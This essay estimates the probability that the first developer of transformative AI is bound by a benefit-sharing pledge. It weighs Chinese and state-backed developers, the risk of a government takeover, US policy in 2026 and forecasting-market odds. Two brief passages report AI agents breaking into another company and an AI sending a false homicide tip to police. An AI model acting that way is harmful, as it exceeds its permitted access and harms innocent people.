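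DeepSeek avoided outside investors until 2026. Its first outside round raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) to pay for compute, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026). Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, led that round and kept control, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that a larger round, of nearly $16 billion, included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions.

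State-backed Chinese companies are closer to the frontier than any other state-backed developers. They are already included in the 5% and 13% chances of a Chinese winner in late 2028 and late 2030, so a separate entry for Chinese state backing would count them twice.

China also has the world's top-ranked supercomputer, LineShine, at a national centre in Shenzhen. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) gives its score as 2.2 exaflops, compared with 1.8 for the top American machine. The ranking is weak evidence of who could train a frontier model, because it measures performance on the high-precision arithmetic used in scientific simulations, and most companies never submit their AI clusters.

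The Gulf states have plenty of money and energy but depend on American chips. The United Arab Emirates funds the laboratory that makes the Falcon models, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns an AI company called Humain. Neither country has produced a model near the frontier. In May 2025, the Emirates and the United States announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with more than twice the power OpenAI had disclosed for all its sites by the end of that year. But OpenAI and Oracle were to operate a one-gigawatt cluster there, so that part of the campus will probably help an American company more than an Emirati one.

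In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Swiss public universities trained a general language model, Apertus, on a national supercomputer that year, but it was well behind the leading models. The best European company, Mistral, has also fallen far behind. Italy's Five Star Movement wants to go further and has called for "state-run artificial intelligence", according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026), though the newspaper objects that the slogan confuses running AI models with keeping data under Italian control.

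No government laboratory is known to train models near the frontier, and no state-backed company outside China does so. A reasonable estimate is a 1% chance that one of them is first in late 2028, and 2% in late 2030. A government is much more likely to take over the leading developer, because it wouldn't have to catch up.

### How a takeover could defeat a pledge

A company's benefit-sharing pledge takes effect only if the company receives the gains, and a government in control could direct them elsewhere.

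During the Second World War, the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. If DuPont had signed a windfall clause, its beneficiaries would have received nothing from one of the century's most important military technologies. A government could similarly order an AI company to run its best model for the state at cost. The company's pledge would still be in force, but it would pay out nothing from this work because the work would earn no profit.

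A government can also take a company's profits while leaving its shareholders in place. The US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, and in 2012 it changed the terms of their rescue so that nearly all their profits went to the Treasury. Ordinary shareholders kept their shares but received no dividends. The OpenAI Foundation could likewise keep its 26% stake in OpenAI and receive no income from it.

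Issuing new shares would have a milder effect. If OpenAI issued the government shares equal to 5% of the enlarged total, the Foundation's stake would fall from 26% to 24.7%. If the government received half of the enlarged total, the stake would fall to 13%. If Anthropic issued the government the same half, a 5% Anthropic fund would shrink to 2.5%.

Finally, a government could forbid the company to pay. Courts generally excuse a party from a contract that the law prevents it from performing, so beneficiaries abroad would have little chance of collecting if Congress banned transfers to them. A government could do any of this and still share the gains generously with its own citizens, but most of the people OpenAI's charter was meant to benefit live in other countries.

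### What Washington can do and has done

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work, but it doesn't give the government ownership of the companies. President Truman went further in 1952 and seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress, and the mills were returned to their owners.

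A lawful purchase would be expensive because the Constitution requires fair compensation. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and OpenAI has been seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Buying both would cost about a third of what the federal government spends in a year.

Officials can still pressure developers without buying anything. In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In June the White House got OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6. Both disputes were about who could use a model, and neither changed who received the profits.

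By September the administration had settled on a voluntary approach. On the 29th, leaders of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred name for AI. They agreed to internal controls, outside audits and an independent oversight committee. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them at the signing. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised to hire the auditors by the end of the year, and the committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027. The reported terms cover safety and security and don't mention sharing profits.

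Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its leader is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that the announcement gave the group no stated authority. Clayton said it had 120 days to report on what the federal government should do, including how to respond better to incidents under its existing powers, according to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026). The report is therefore due around the beginning of February.

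The Force soon took a harder line. Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, and the White House responded that companies must report such incidents and repair the damage. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes the Force's warning that the process "is not optional". In November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate AI investigations and prosecutions. Its remit covers misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudulent companies, according to *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) by the law firm Bracewell.

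These bodies are evidence that the government wants more information and influence, but there is little sign so far that it wants to run a laboratory. However, the heads of intelligence and military technology now meet the companies regularly, so the government could organise a takeover faster than it could have a year ago.

### Proposals for a public stake

The government could also become a part-owner. Trump said in June that it might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). In July, Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Altman wanted each leading AI company to give 5% of its equity to American sovereign funds. VandeHei and Allen write that Altman has in mind something like Alaska's oil fund, which pays residents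 a yearly dividend, and that the plan would probably need approval from Congress.

A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $70 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation, but it wouldn't give the US government control. The government took no board seat when it bought 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion in 2025. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Trump said "I might" when asked whether he would also take stakes in those two companies. It also cites a July report that Anthropic had held no talks with the administration about ownership.

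Altman's proposal would raise the coverage rate much more than it would strengthen OpenAI's own pledge. OpenAI is the only developer with an equity set-aside. If Google, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic also handed over 5% each, every leading American company would have one, so the winner would be covered whichever of them it was. However, all the beneficiaries would be American.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill for a public stake of 50%, which could give the government control, depending on how many votes the shares carried and who cast them. The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their Senate majority at 56 to 44. Even if every Democrat supported the bill, they would fall short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster and the 67 needed to override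 a veto. Any such law before January 2029 therefore needs Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Trump opposes new regulation but likes public stakes, so a small stake is more likely than a large one.

### Chinese companies and the party

A Chinese company that made a pledge would need the Communist Party's continuing consent to keep it. Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence work and to support party organisations inside the firm. State bodies also hold small "golden shares" in some technology businesses, including a 1% stake in an important ByteDance subsidiary that came with a board seat. In 2020, regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group's $37 billion share offering two days before trading was due to start.

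Payments abroad would be especially difficult because China restricts how much money can leave the country. A company that promised part of its profits to people worldwide would need official permission to send the money, and the party could refuse if it regarded the profits as a national asset. Liang's control of DeepSeek wouldn't help, since it protects him from other shareholders but not from the state.

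The party can also make companies share their wealth when they haven't pledged to. Xi Jinping called for "common prosperity" in August 2021, and Tencent set aside 50 billion yuan for it the next day. Alibaba followed with 100 billion. Neither company could safely have ignored the call. Both programmes were mainly for people in China.

American officials also put pressure on companies, but Anthropic was able to sue the government, while a Chinese company would have little chance of beating the Communist Party in court. Someone who gives a firm American pledge a 50% chance of holding might reasonably give the same pledge 20% if a Chinese company signed it. This doesn't currently affect the estimate, which assumes that no Chinese laboratory has made a pledge.

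### What earlier technology races suggest

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) tabulates when different countries acquired strategic technologies such as nuclear weapons, satellites and long-range missiles. The gap between first and second varied a great deal:

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
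| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |

China's current lag in AI, about seven months, is near the short end of this range. But the lags depend on what counts as the same technology. The Soviet bomb of 1953 had a different and weaker design. The first Soviet bomb to use the American two-stage method came in November 1955, and measured to that bomb the lag is three years. Spies also helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb sooner, so the four-year lag would otherwise have been longer.

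The likelihood that a state wins the next race can't be estimated from a handful of past races between two superpowers. Governments started those races, paid for them and were the only customers. Companies such as DuPont worked as contractors, while the state owned the plants and the weapons. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. Anthropic's payments over the next year are twice that, and most of the money comes from customers and investors.

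This makes it harder for a government to start a rival project from scratch, but the nuclear case suggests that a government could still control the technology once it exists. Congress made fissile material a government monopoly in 1946 and didn't let private companies own reactors until 1954. In computing, by contrast, the American military paid for much of the early research, but private companies ended up with most of the profits.

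A state has also offered to share a technology after developing it first. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, but it wanted to keep its bombs until inspections were in place, and the Soviet Union refused. The offer was probably sincere in part, but it failed because the United States, which had the lead, wanted to set the terms.

### Whether governments will take over in time

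The main argument for a takeover is security. In July a group of OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and in September OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra in the highest category of its own cyber-risk scale. A government that thinks the next system could decide a war will find it hard to leave it with a private board. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, makes the case from the left, comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction controlled by a few oligarchs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more hawkish case in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* and predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

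Public opinion could push the same way. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. They also describe a business group's call for government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. That power would give an administration a good deal of bargaining power, though not ownership.

One argument against expecting a takeover is that the government can usually get what it wants without one. It can buy access to the best models, delay a release or demand information while investors pay for the chips. Taking over would make it responsible for a business it doesn't know how to run, and many researchers could resign. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls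 for political control or public ownership. Governments have acted on few of those calls, which is a fair reason to discount the current ones, though a weaker reason if AI resembles nuclear weapons more than the telephone.

Some of the talk of nationalisation may also be self-interested. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, claims that AI companies want the government involved so that it takes on their legal liabilities. Il Foglio points out that neither Altman nor Anthropic's Dario Amodei has mentioned nationalisation. Both have asked for federal rules, which would leave their companies in private hands.

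Whether a state could be first or take over the leader depends largely on timing. If progress is gradual and public, officials will have years of warning. If a company reaches transformative AI through a few months of automated research, the government may find out only when the company is already first. A takeover then would not change who was first, but it could still stop the company from paying what it had promised.

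Aschenbrenner gives a date but no probability, and few other forecasters have published a probability, so any figure has to be a judgement. A 2% yearly chance that the US government takes over the leading developer seems fair while Trump is president, given his dislike of regulation, and 4% a year seems fair from 2029. A further 5% covers the chance that the government steps in during the final months or just after success, when the stakes are clear. The total chance is then about 9% if transformative AI arrives in late 2028 and 16% if it arrives in late 2030. Someone who finds Aschenbrenner convincing would reasonably put the total at 50% or more.

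### Adding takeovers and laws to the estimate

Let *g* be the chance of a takeover, and *k* the chance that the government would keep a pledge that the company would have kept. The chance *c* that a live pledge binds the winner then becomes:

adjusted *c* = *c* × (1 − *g* + *gk*)

The table starts with a pledge whose *c* is 0.51, the value worked out earlier.

| Chance of a takeover (*g*) | Government keeps 30% of pledges | Government keeps none |
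|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 16% | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.26 |

At the lower two chances of a takeover, the risk of one lowers the pledge's chances by three to eight percentage points, which is less than the ordinary risk that the company abandons it. At 50%, a takeover becomes one of the largest risks to the pledge. The 30% is a guess. It should be higher for OpenAI's set-aside, since a charity already owns the shares and state attorneys general would defend it, and lower for a promise that the company hasn't yet carried out.

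A state could also require by law that a company share its gains, even if the company promised nothing. Such a law should count only if it passes before anyone knows who will win and reserves part of the gains from very powerful AI for the public, since it is then much like a pledge by the state on behalf of all its companies. The United States already taxes corporate profits at 21%, so if any tax were enough, every American winner would be covered today and the question would be trivial.

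If *ℓ* is the chance that such a law is in force and survives, the chance that the winner must share, through either a pledge or a law, is:

chance of sharing = *c* + (1 − *c*)*ℓ*

Given the votes in Congress, 5% seems reasonable for late 2028. By late 2030 a new president will have been in office for almost two years, and 20% is defensible. For a company with an adjusted *c* of 0.45 in late 2030, the law would raise the chance of sharing to 56%. For Meta or Microsoft, which have no equity pledge, the chance would rise from zero to 20%.

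The formula treats the law and the pledge as independent, which is too optimistic. A government that has seized the winning developer could also repeal the law, and a company facing a compulsory 5% contribution might cut its voluntary one. The law also wouldn't bind a winner in another country. The coverage rate for pledges is best calculated first, with the effect of a law shown separately, because a law that favours one country's citizens doesn't replace a promise to everyone.

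## Combining the evidence into a probability

The coverage rate is each actor's chance of being first times the chance that a live pledge then binds it, summed over all actors. The main calculation assumes that transformative AI arrives in late 2029, three years from now. If a pledge must be at least an equity set-aside to count, the coverage rate is about 26%, which leaves a 74% chance that an uncommitted actor is first. Of those 74 percentage points, 42 come from actors that have made no set-aside and 32 from set-asides that lapse, fail or never take effect.

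### Each actor's chance of being first

| Actor | Chance of being first in late 2029 | Equity set-aside today |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32% | Yes |
| Anthropic | 26% | Awaiting stockholder approval |
| Google | 21% | No |
| Chinese developers | 9% | No |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 4% | No |
| Meta | 4% | No |
| State-run and state-backed projects outside China | 2% | No |
| Everyone else | 2% | No |

The 9% for Chinese developers, including state-backed companies, is halfway between the earlier estimates of 5% for late 2028 and 13% for late 2030. The 2% for other state projects is the top of the earlier range of 1% to 2%. It excludes the chance that a government takes over a leading company, which enters the calculation later as a risk to that company's pledge.

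American companies outside the top three get 10% between them. SpaceX and Meta have the chips to compete but were six or seven points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index in August, so they get 4% each. The last 2% is for start-ups, European companies and anyone not yet heard of, and may be too low. *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, counts laboratories that join the leaders within two years of being founded. In June 2026, its 41 forecasters gave even odds that at least two would do so. But a new laboratory can count as a leading one without coming first, and no company founded since 2023 has held the lead.

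That leaves 79% for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One way to divide it is to average each company's share of compute with its share of time at the top of the index, crediting Anthropic with the weeks when only its partners had Mythos Preview. This gives OpenAI 37%, Anthropic 26% and Google 16%. Another is to treat the three as equals, at about 26% each, because the lead has changed so often that today's order is weak evidence of the order in 2029. The table uses the average of the two methods.

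Recent results are consistent with a close contest. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a programming benchmark, compared with 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 61.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Gemini scored 53.9%, Fable 51.4% and Astra 41.4%. OpenAI has since released a newer Astra. None of this justifies assigning any of the three developers a dominant share of the probability.

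### The result for each grade of pledge

If every equity set-aside held, coverage would be 32% plus 26%, or 58%. The table below starts from 58% and applies the discounts from earlier sections one at a time.

| Assumption added | Coverage rate | Chance of an uncommitted winner |
|---|---|---|
| Both set-asides hold for certain | 58% | 42% |
| Anthropic's fund has a 90% chance of stockholder approval | 55% | 45% |
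| Each pledge has a 10% yearly chance of lapsing, for three years | 40% | 60% |
| A winner honours a surviving pledge 70% of the time | 28% | 72% |
| A 12% chance of a government takeover, after which 30% of pledges survive | 26% | 74% |

The 90% is a judgement. I put it that high because Anthropic's founders can approve the fund with their own votes if the question goes to a general stockholder vote, and they would be embarrassed to abandon it weeks after a share offering that featured it. The 12% is the earlier takeover estimate, extended to late 2029. After all the discounts, *c* is 0.47 for OpenAI and 0.42 for Anthropic.

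The third row gives a 60% chance that no benefit-sharing pledge is in force on the day transformative AI arrives. The last two rows raise this to 74% by adding the chance that a pledge is in force that day but fails soon afterwards, when its maker or a government sees how much money is at stake. The 74% is the figure for readers who want to know whether the public will receive anything, since the 60% covers only what was promised.

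The same discounts can be applied to the other grades:

| Grade of pledge | Who has made one | Coverage if every pledge holds | Coverage after discounts | Chance of an uncommitted winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated intention, generous reading | OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX, Google, Meta | 87% | 41% | 59% |
| Stated intention, strict reading | OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX | 62% | 29% | 71% |
| Equity set-aside | OpenAI and, if approved, Anthropic | 58% | 26% | 74% |
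| Windfall formula | Nobody | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The discounts are poorly suited to stated intentions. A developer can easily leave a vague promise in place, as OpenAI has done with its charter since 2018, so a lapse rate of 10% a year may be too high. It can also easily claim to have kept the promise. If OpenAI gave every American a free subscription, its lawyers could say that it had used its influence for everyone's benefit, and nobody could point to a figure that it had missed. The 41% is therefore a rough guide to how often some promise will exist, but is little help in estimating how often anyone will be paid.

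The bottom row is simple because no developer has signed a windfall clause. AABoyles (2020), in *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*, asked Metaculus users whether one would do so by 2025. The 121 forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and none did. In October 2026, 41 Metaculus forecasters also gave a 1% chance that such a clause will have been activated five years after AGI. That condition is harder to meet, since a developer has to sign a clause and then earn enough to trigger it. Anyone who objects to a flat 100% could reasonably write 98% or 99%.

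A law could make the winner share even without a pledge. Earlier estimates put the chance of such an American law at 5% in late 2028 and 20% in late 2030, so 12% is about right for late 2029. Assuming the law would bind any American company, including this possibility raises the chance that the winner has to share from 26% to 33%.

### Which inputs matter most

Most of these numbers are judgements, so the table below changes one input at a time to show which ones most affect the final probability. The other inputs stay fixed, except that when one actor's chance of being first changes, the other actors' chances grow or shrink proportionally to compensate.

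| Input | Main value | Range tried | Chance of an uncommitted winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a winner honours a surviving pledge | 70% | 90% to 40% | 67% to 85% |
| Yearly lapse rate | 10% | 4% to 22% | 69% to 83% |
| Anthropic's stockholders approve the fund | 90% likely | Certain to never | 73% to 85% |
| Combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic | 58% | 76% to 53% | 66% to 76% |
| Google's status | No set-aside | A set-aside like the others' | 64% |
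| Chance of a government takeover | 12% | 0% to 50% | 72% to 82% |
| Chinese share | 9% | 3% to 25% | 72% to 79% |

The top two inputs both concern whether companies keep their pledges, and they have the least evidence behind them. The lapse rate is based on a handful of pledges, and there are no cases to show how likely the first company to reach transformative AI is to honour its pledge, because no company has reached it yet.

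Of the companies that have made no set-aside, Google could change the result the most. If it made one as firm as OpenAI's, the chance of an uncommitted winner would fall from 74% to 64%. The same commitment from either Meta or SpaceX would lower it by less than two percentage points.

The Chinese share gets far more public attention than any of these, yet almost tripling it adds only five points, partly because the pledges are so unreliable. When probability moves from OpenAI to a Chinese laboratory, it moves from a company with a 47% chance of being bound to one with no chance. Whether an American company wins would matter more if American pledges were firmer. If every pledge were certain to hold, the same range for China would move the answer from 38% to 52%.

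The inputs could also be wrong together. The chance of an uncommitted winner is 39% if the first four inputs and the takeover risk all take their most favourable values, and 96% if they all take their least favourable. Neither extreme is likely, but some errors would tend to occur together. Fierce competition would make companies more likely to drop their pledges before they win, and it would leave a winner with angrier investors and a stronger excuse for keeping the money.

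### Arrival in 2028 or 2035

Forecasts of the arrival date differ by decades. In October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was November 2030, with a quarter of the probability before late March 2028 and a quarter after October 2036. The median for transformative AI itself was later, at February 2039, in a November 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023), when 156 people had answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a still later median from its expert panel, which expects AGI by 2050, on the condition that it arrives this century, with a 25% chance by 2039.

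| | Late 2028 | Late 2029 | Late 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 35% | 32% | 17% |
| Anthropic | 29% | 26% | 13% |
| Google | 23% | 21% | 16% |
| SpaceX and Meta together | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| Chinese developers | 5% | 9% | 27% |
| State-run and state-backed projects outside China | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Everyone else | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Chance that a pledge has not lapsed | 81% | 73% | 39% |
| Chance of a government takeover | 9% | 12% | 31% |
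| Coverage if both set-asides hold | 64% | 58% | 30% |
| Coverage after discounts | 32% | 26% | 6% |
| Chance of an uncommitted winner | 68% | 74% | 94% |

The existing pledges are most likely to cover whoever reaches transformative AI first if it arrives in late 2028. The pledges would have had less time to lapse, trailing competitors would have had less time to catch up, and export controls on chips would still give American companies a large advantage. Even then, the chance that a developer or state with no pledge gets there first is about two in three.

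By 2035, almost every factor has shifted toward a developer or state with no pledge getting there first. The 27% for China is a weighted average of two cases. In the first, judged to be 40% likely, the American lead has vanished and the two sides have even odds. In the second, China's chance is about 12%, which comes from running the earlier overtaking calculation for nine years. AI Futures Project thinks that firm enforcement of chip controls could preserve a strong American lead to 2035 and beyond, so for a reader who expects firm enforcement, China's share would be perhaps 15%.

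The larger share for newcomers is also uncertain. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts how many actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that 46% expected the ability to stay with a few actors and 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Few chose anything in between. Brandt and Segal think the experts split over whether better models will keep needing more compute. If they do, the 2035 column should look more like the 2029 one. If a method that needs less compute replaces today's, 12% for everyone else could be much too low.

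A more serious weakness of the 94% estimate is that it assumes pledges can lapse over nine years but no one makes a new one, although Anthropic announced its fund only two months ago. If each company outside China without a live set-aside instead has a 5% chance each year of making one, coverage in 2035 rises from 6% to 13%, and the chance of an uncommitted winner falls to 87%. For late 2029, the same change lowers the chance only from 74% to 71%. New pledges at that rate would help, but they wouldn't make up for the loss of the old ones and the spread of the race to actors who have promised nothing.

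A reader who can't choose between the three dates can average them. Equal weights give a 79% chance of an uncommitted winner.

### Why counting signatories misleads

It is tempting to measure progress by the number of developers that have made a pledge. That number can be high while the coverage rate is low, or the reverse. For *n* actors, the two are related by:

coverage rate = average *c* + *n* × covariance of *p* and *c*

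The covariance is positive if the actors with better chances of winning also have firmer pledges, and negative if the pledges come mainly from actors with poor chances. The formula follows from the definition of covariance, which is the average of *p* × *c* minus the product of the average *p* and the average *c*. The chances of winning add up to one, so the average *p* is 1/*n*. Multiplying the covariance by *n* therefore gives the coverage rate minus the average *c*.

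In a hypothetical field of ten developers, two each have a 40% chance of reaching transformative AI first and have made no pledge. The other eight each have a 2.5% chance and have signed a pledge that is certain to hold. Although 80% of developers have signed, coverage, the chance that the first to get there is bound by a pledge, is only 8 × 2.5%, or 20%. The covariance between a developer's chance of being first and whether it has signed is −0.06, and multiplying that by the ten developers gives the 60-point difference.

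With the real figures, the average currently understates coverage instead. Two of the eight rows in the main table have an equity set-aside, so the average is 25% if both hold, but coverage is 58% because those two are the favourites. The average also depends on how the rows are drawn. Listing DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai separately would lower the average but not the coverage rate.

A campaign for more pledges could multiply the number of signatories by 11 by persuading 20 start-ups to set aside equity. Coverage would rise by at most two points, even if those start-ups made up the whole of the "everyone else" row, whereas Google's signature alone could add 21. Small companies are easier to persuade because they have fewer shareholders and a windfall looks remote to them, so a campaign that measures success by counting signatories will tend to spend its time on companies that add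 little coverage. Early signatures from small companies could still help by making the idea look normal, and one of those companies might eventually take the lead, though Anthropic is the only start-up to have done so since GPT-4.

### The expected share of the gains

The coverage rate counts a company that gives away 5% in the same way as one that gives away half. Weighting each pledge by its size gives a very different picture. OpenAI's Foundation received 26% of the company's shares and Anthropic has proposed a fund with 5%. If both hold for certain, the expected share of the winner's gains that goes to public purposes is:

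0.32 × 26% + 0.26 × 5% = 9.6%

Sultan and Shah report Anthropic's own figure of roughly 20%, which also counts gifts that its founders and employees have promised. Using 20% instead of 5% raises the expected share to 13.5%. After the discounts for lapses, broken promises and takeovers, the expected share is 4.4% with the 5% figure and 6.1% with the 20% figure. For late 2035, the expected share is about 1% with the 5% figure.

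OpenAI accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the 4.4% expected share, so the expected share is far more sensitive to OpenAI's chance of winning than the coverage rate is. Moving ten percentage points of winning probability from OpenAI to Anthropic lowers the coverage rate by only half a point but cuts the expected share from 4.4% to 3.4%.

If Anthropic grew tenfold and its board agreed to every 2% step, the fund would reach about 15% and the expected share with no discounts would be 12.2%. The board can refuse, so treating 15% as a promise would be a mistake.

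These are all shares of what the winning company's owners receive. They exclude the effects on customers who get better products for less money, workers whose wages rise or fall, rival companies and tax authorities. Even a low expected share could still matter, because a tenth of a fortune made from transformative AI could be the largest charitable gift in history.

### Direct forecasts of who will be first

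The estimates above build an answer from parts. Another approach is to ask people directly who will reach transformative AI first. Few such forecasts exist, and most have well under a hundred participants.

The closest match is the Metaculus question *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?*, which opened on 7 August 2025. Early on, 61 forecasters gave Alphabet, Google's parent company, a 34.6% chance, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%. By June 2026, there were 78 forecasters and Anthropic had passed OpenAI. The number of forecasters had reached 98 by October.

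Manifold, where people bet with play money, has a similar market called *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, which had 60 traders in November 2025. It defines AGI mainly as the ability to do at least 95% of remote jobs as well as a professional. That resembles Karnofsky's jobs condition, but the winner is whoever first reveals such a system publicly, so a company that kept one secret could lose. If nobody has succeeded by 2030, the market pays out on whoever has made the most progress.

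| Who is first | Estimate for late 2029 | Metaculus, June 2026 | Manifold, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 21% | 33% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 22% | 29% (with Microsoft) |
| Anthropic | 26% | 26% | 12% |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 4% | Not shown | 10% |
| Meta | 4% | Not shown | 6% |
| Another company, including Chinese ones | 11% | 11% ("Other") | 10% |
| A government | 2% | Not shown | 9% |

Metaculus users put Google's odds much higher than the main estimate does. They may give more weight to its chips and profits, which is reasonable if they expect AGI to take longer than three years. Combining their odds with the same values of *c* gives coverage of 21% and a 79% chance of an uncommitted winner. Manifold's odds give 81%, though they date from before Anthropic's rise in 2026. Averaging the main estimate with Metaculus gives 76%, so a large disagreement about Google moves the answer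 by two points.

The forecasts about governments are a check on the takeover estimate. The main calculation has a 2% chance for state projects outside China and a 12% chance of a takeover, some of which would happen only after the company had succeeded. In October 2026, 97 forecasters on Metaculus gave an 11% chance that the first AGI comes from a group within a government project, and 129 gave an 87% chance that it comes from a for-profit company. On an older Metaculus question about whether the group would be part of a nationalised organisation, 69 forecasters gave a 12% chance in late 2024. Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023) uses the right term and had governments at 15% and for-profit companies at 76% in July 2025, but its options added up to 106%. These figures all fit a takeover risk of around 10%, and would fit a risk of 50% badly.

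In June 2026, 113 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 44% chance that the US government will require security clearances for research leaders at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic before 2028. Clearances would give officials a say in who works there without affecting the profits. The Metaculus question on whether any AI company will be nationalised before 2030 had only three forecasters, too few to use.

Forecasts by country are even weaker. Manifold's *Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?* had 24 traders and gave the United States 38% and China 22%. It resolves to the first country whose economy grows at an annual rate of over 30%, which may depend more on building factories and robots than on inventing the model. Manifold's *Will China or the US announce ‘AGI’ first?* had three traders and doesn't distinguish between the two countries, since it resolves "yes" if either makes the announcement.

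Real-money bets on AGI are mostly about announcements. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* reproduces a contract from the exchange Kalshi that in June 2026 implied a 64% chance of an announcement before 2029. The contract pays if any company explicitly states that it has achieved AGI, so an overconfident claim could trigger payment. The Information reported that prices on Kalshi and its competitor Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would make such an announcement in the following year. The same article mentions two Manifold markets with Google DeepMind as the favourite to develop AGI first.

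Markets on the best current model attract more money, but they don't forecast who will reach transformative AI first. Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* resolves on the Arena leaderboard, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. The market covers only models released by one day, and popularity with voters is only loosely related to the ability to do scientists' work unaided. The American lead on Arena also doesn't show which country will be first. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points, according to Fortune (2026), which on the usual scale for such ratings means voters would prefer the American answer about 56% of the time.

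Expert surveys haven't asked who will reach transformative AI first. The Forecasting Research Institute asks when AGI will arrive, and the Council on Foreign Relations asks how widely the ability to build frontier AI will spread. When Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2026 which country is more advanced in AI today, three times as many chose China as the United States, although the evaluators measured the United States as ahead. The closest thing to an expert forecast is still Lin Junyang's estimate that a Chinese company has a 20% chance or less of leading in three to five years.

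### Common errors

Today's leader may not reach transformative AI first, because the lead can change quickly. On 10 December 2025 Google had the top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Treating the leader as the certain winner would have put coverage at 0% that day, since Google has no set-aside, and at 100% the next day, when OpenAI took the lead. Bettors on Kalshi's market for the best model also relied too much on the current leader, though with less certainty. *Prediction markets* (Hiner, 2025) reports that traders broadly agreed on ChatGPT when the market opened in November 2024, but that a year later Google was the favourite to win in 2026. By March 2026 an Anthropic model was at the top of the leaderboard they were betting on.

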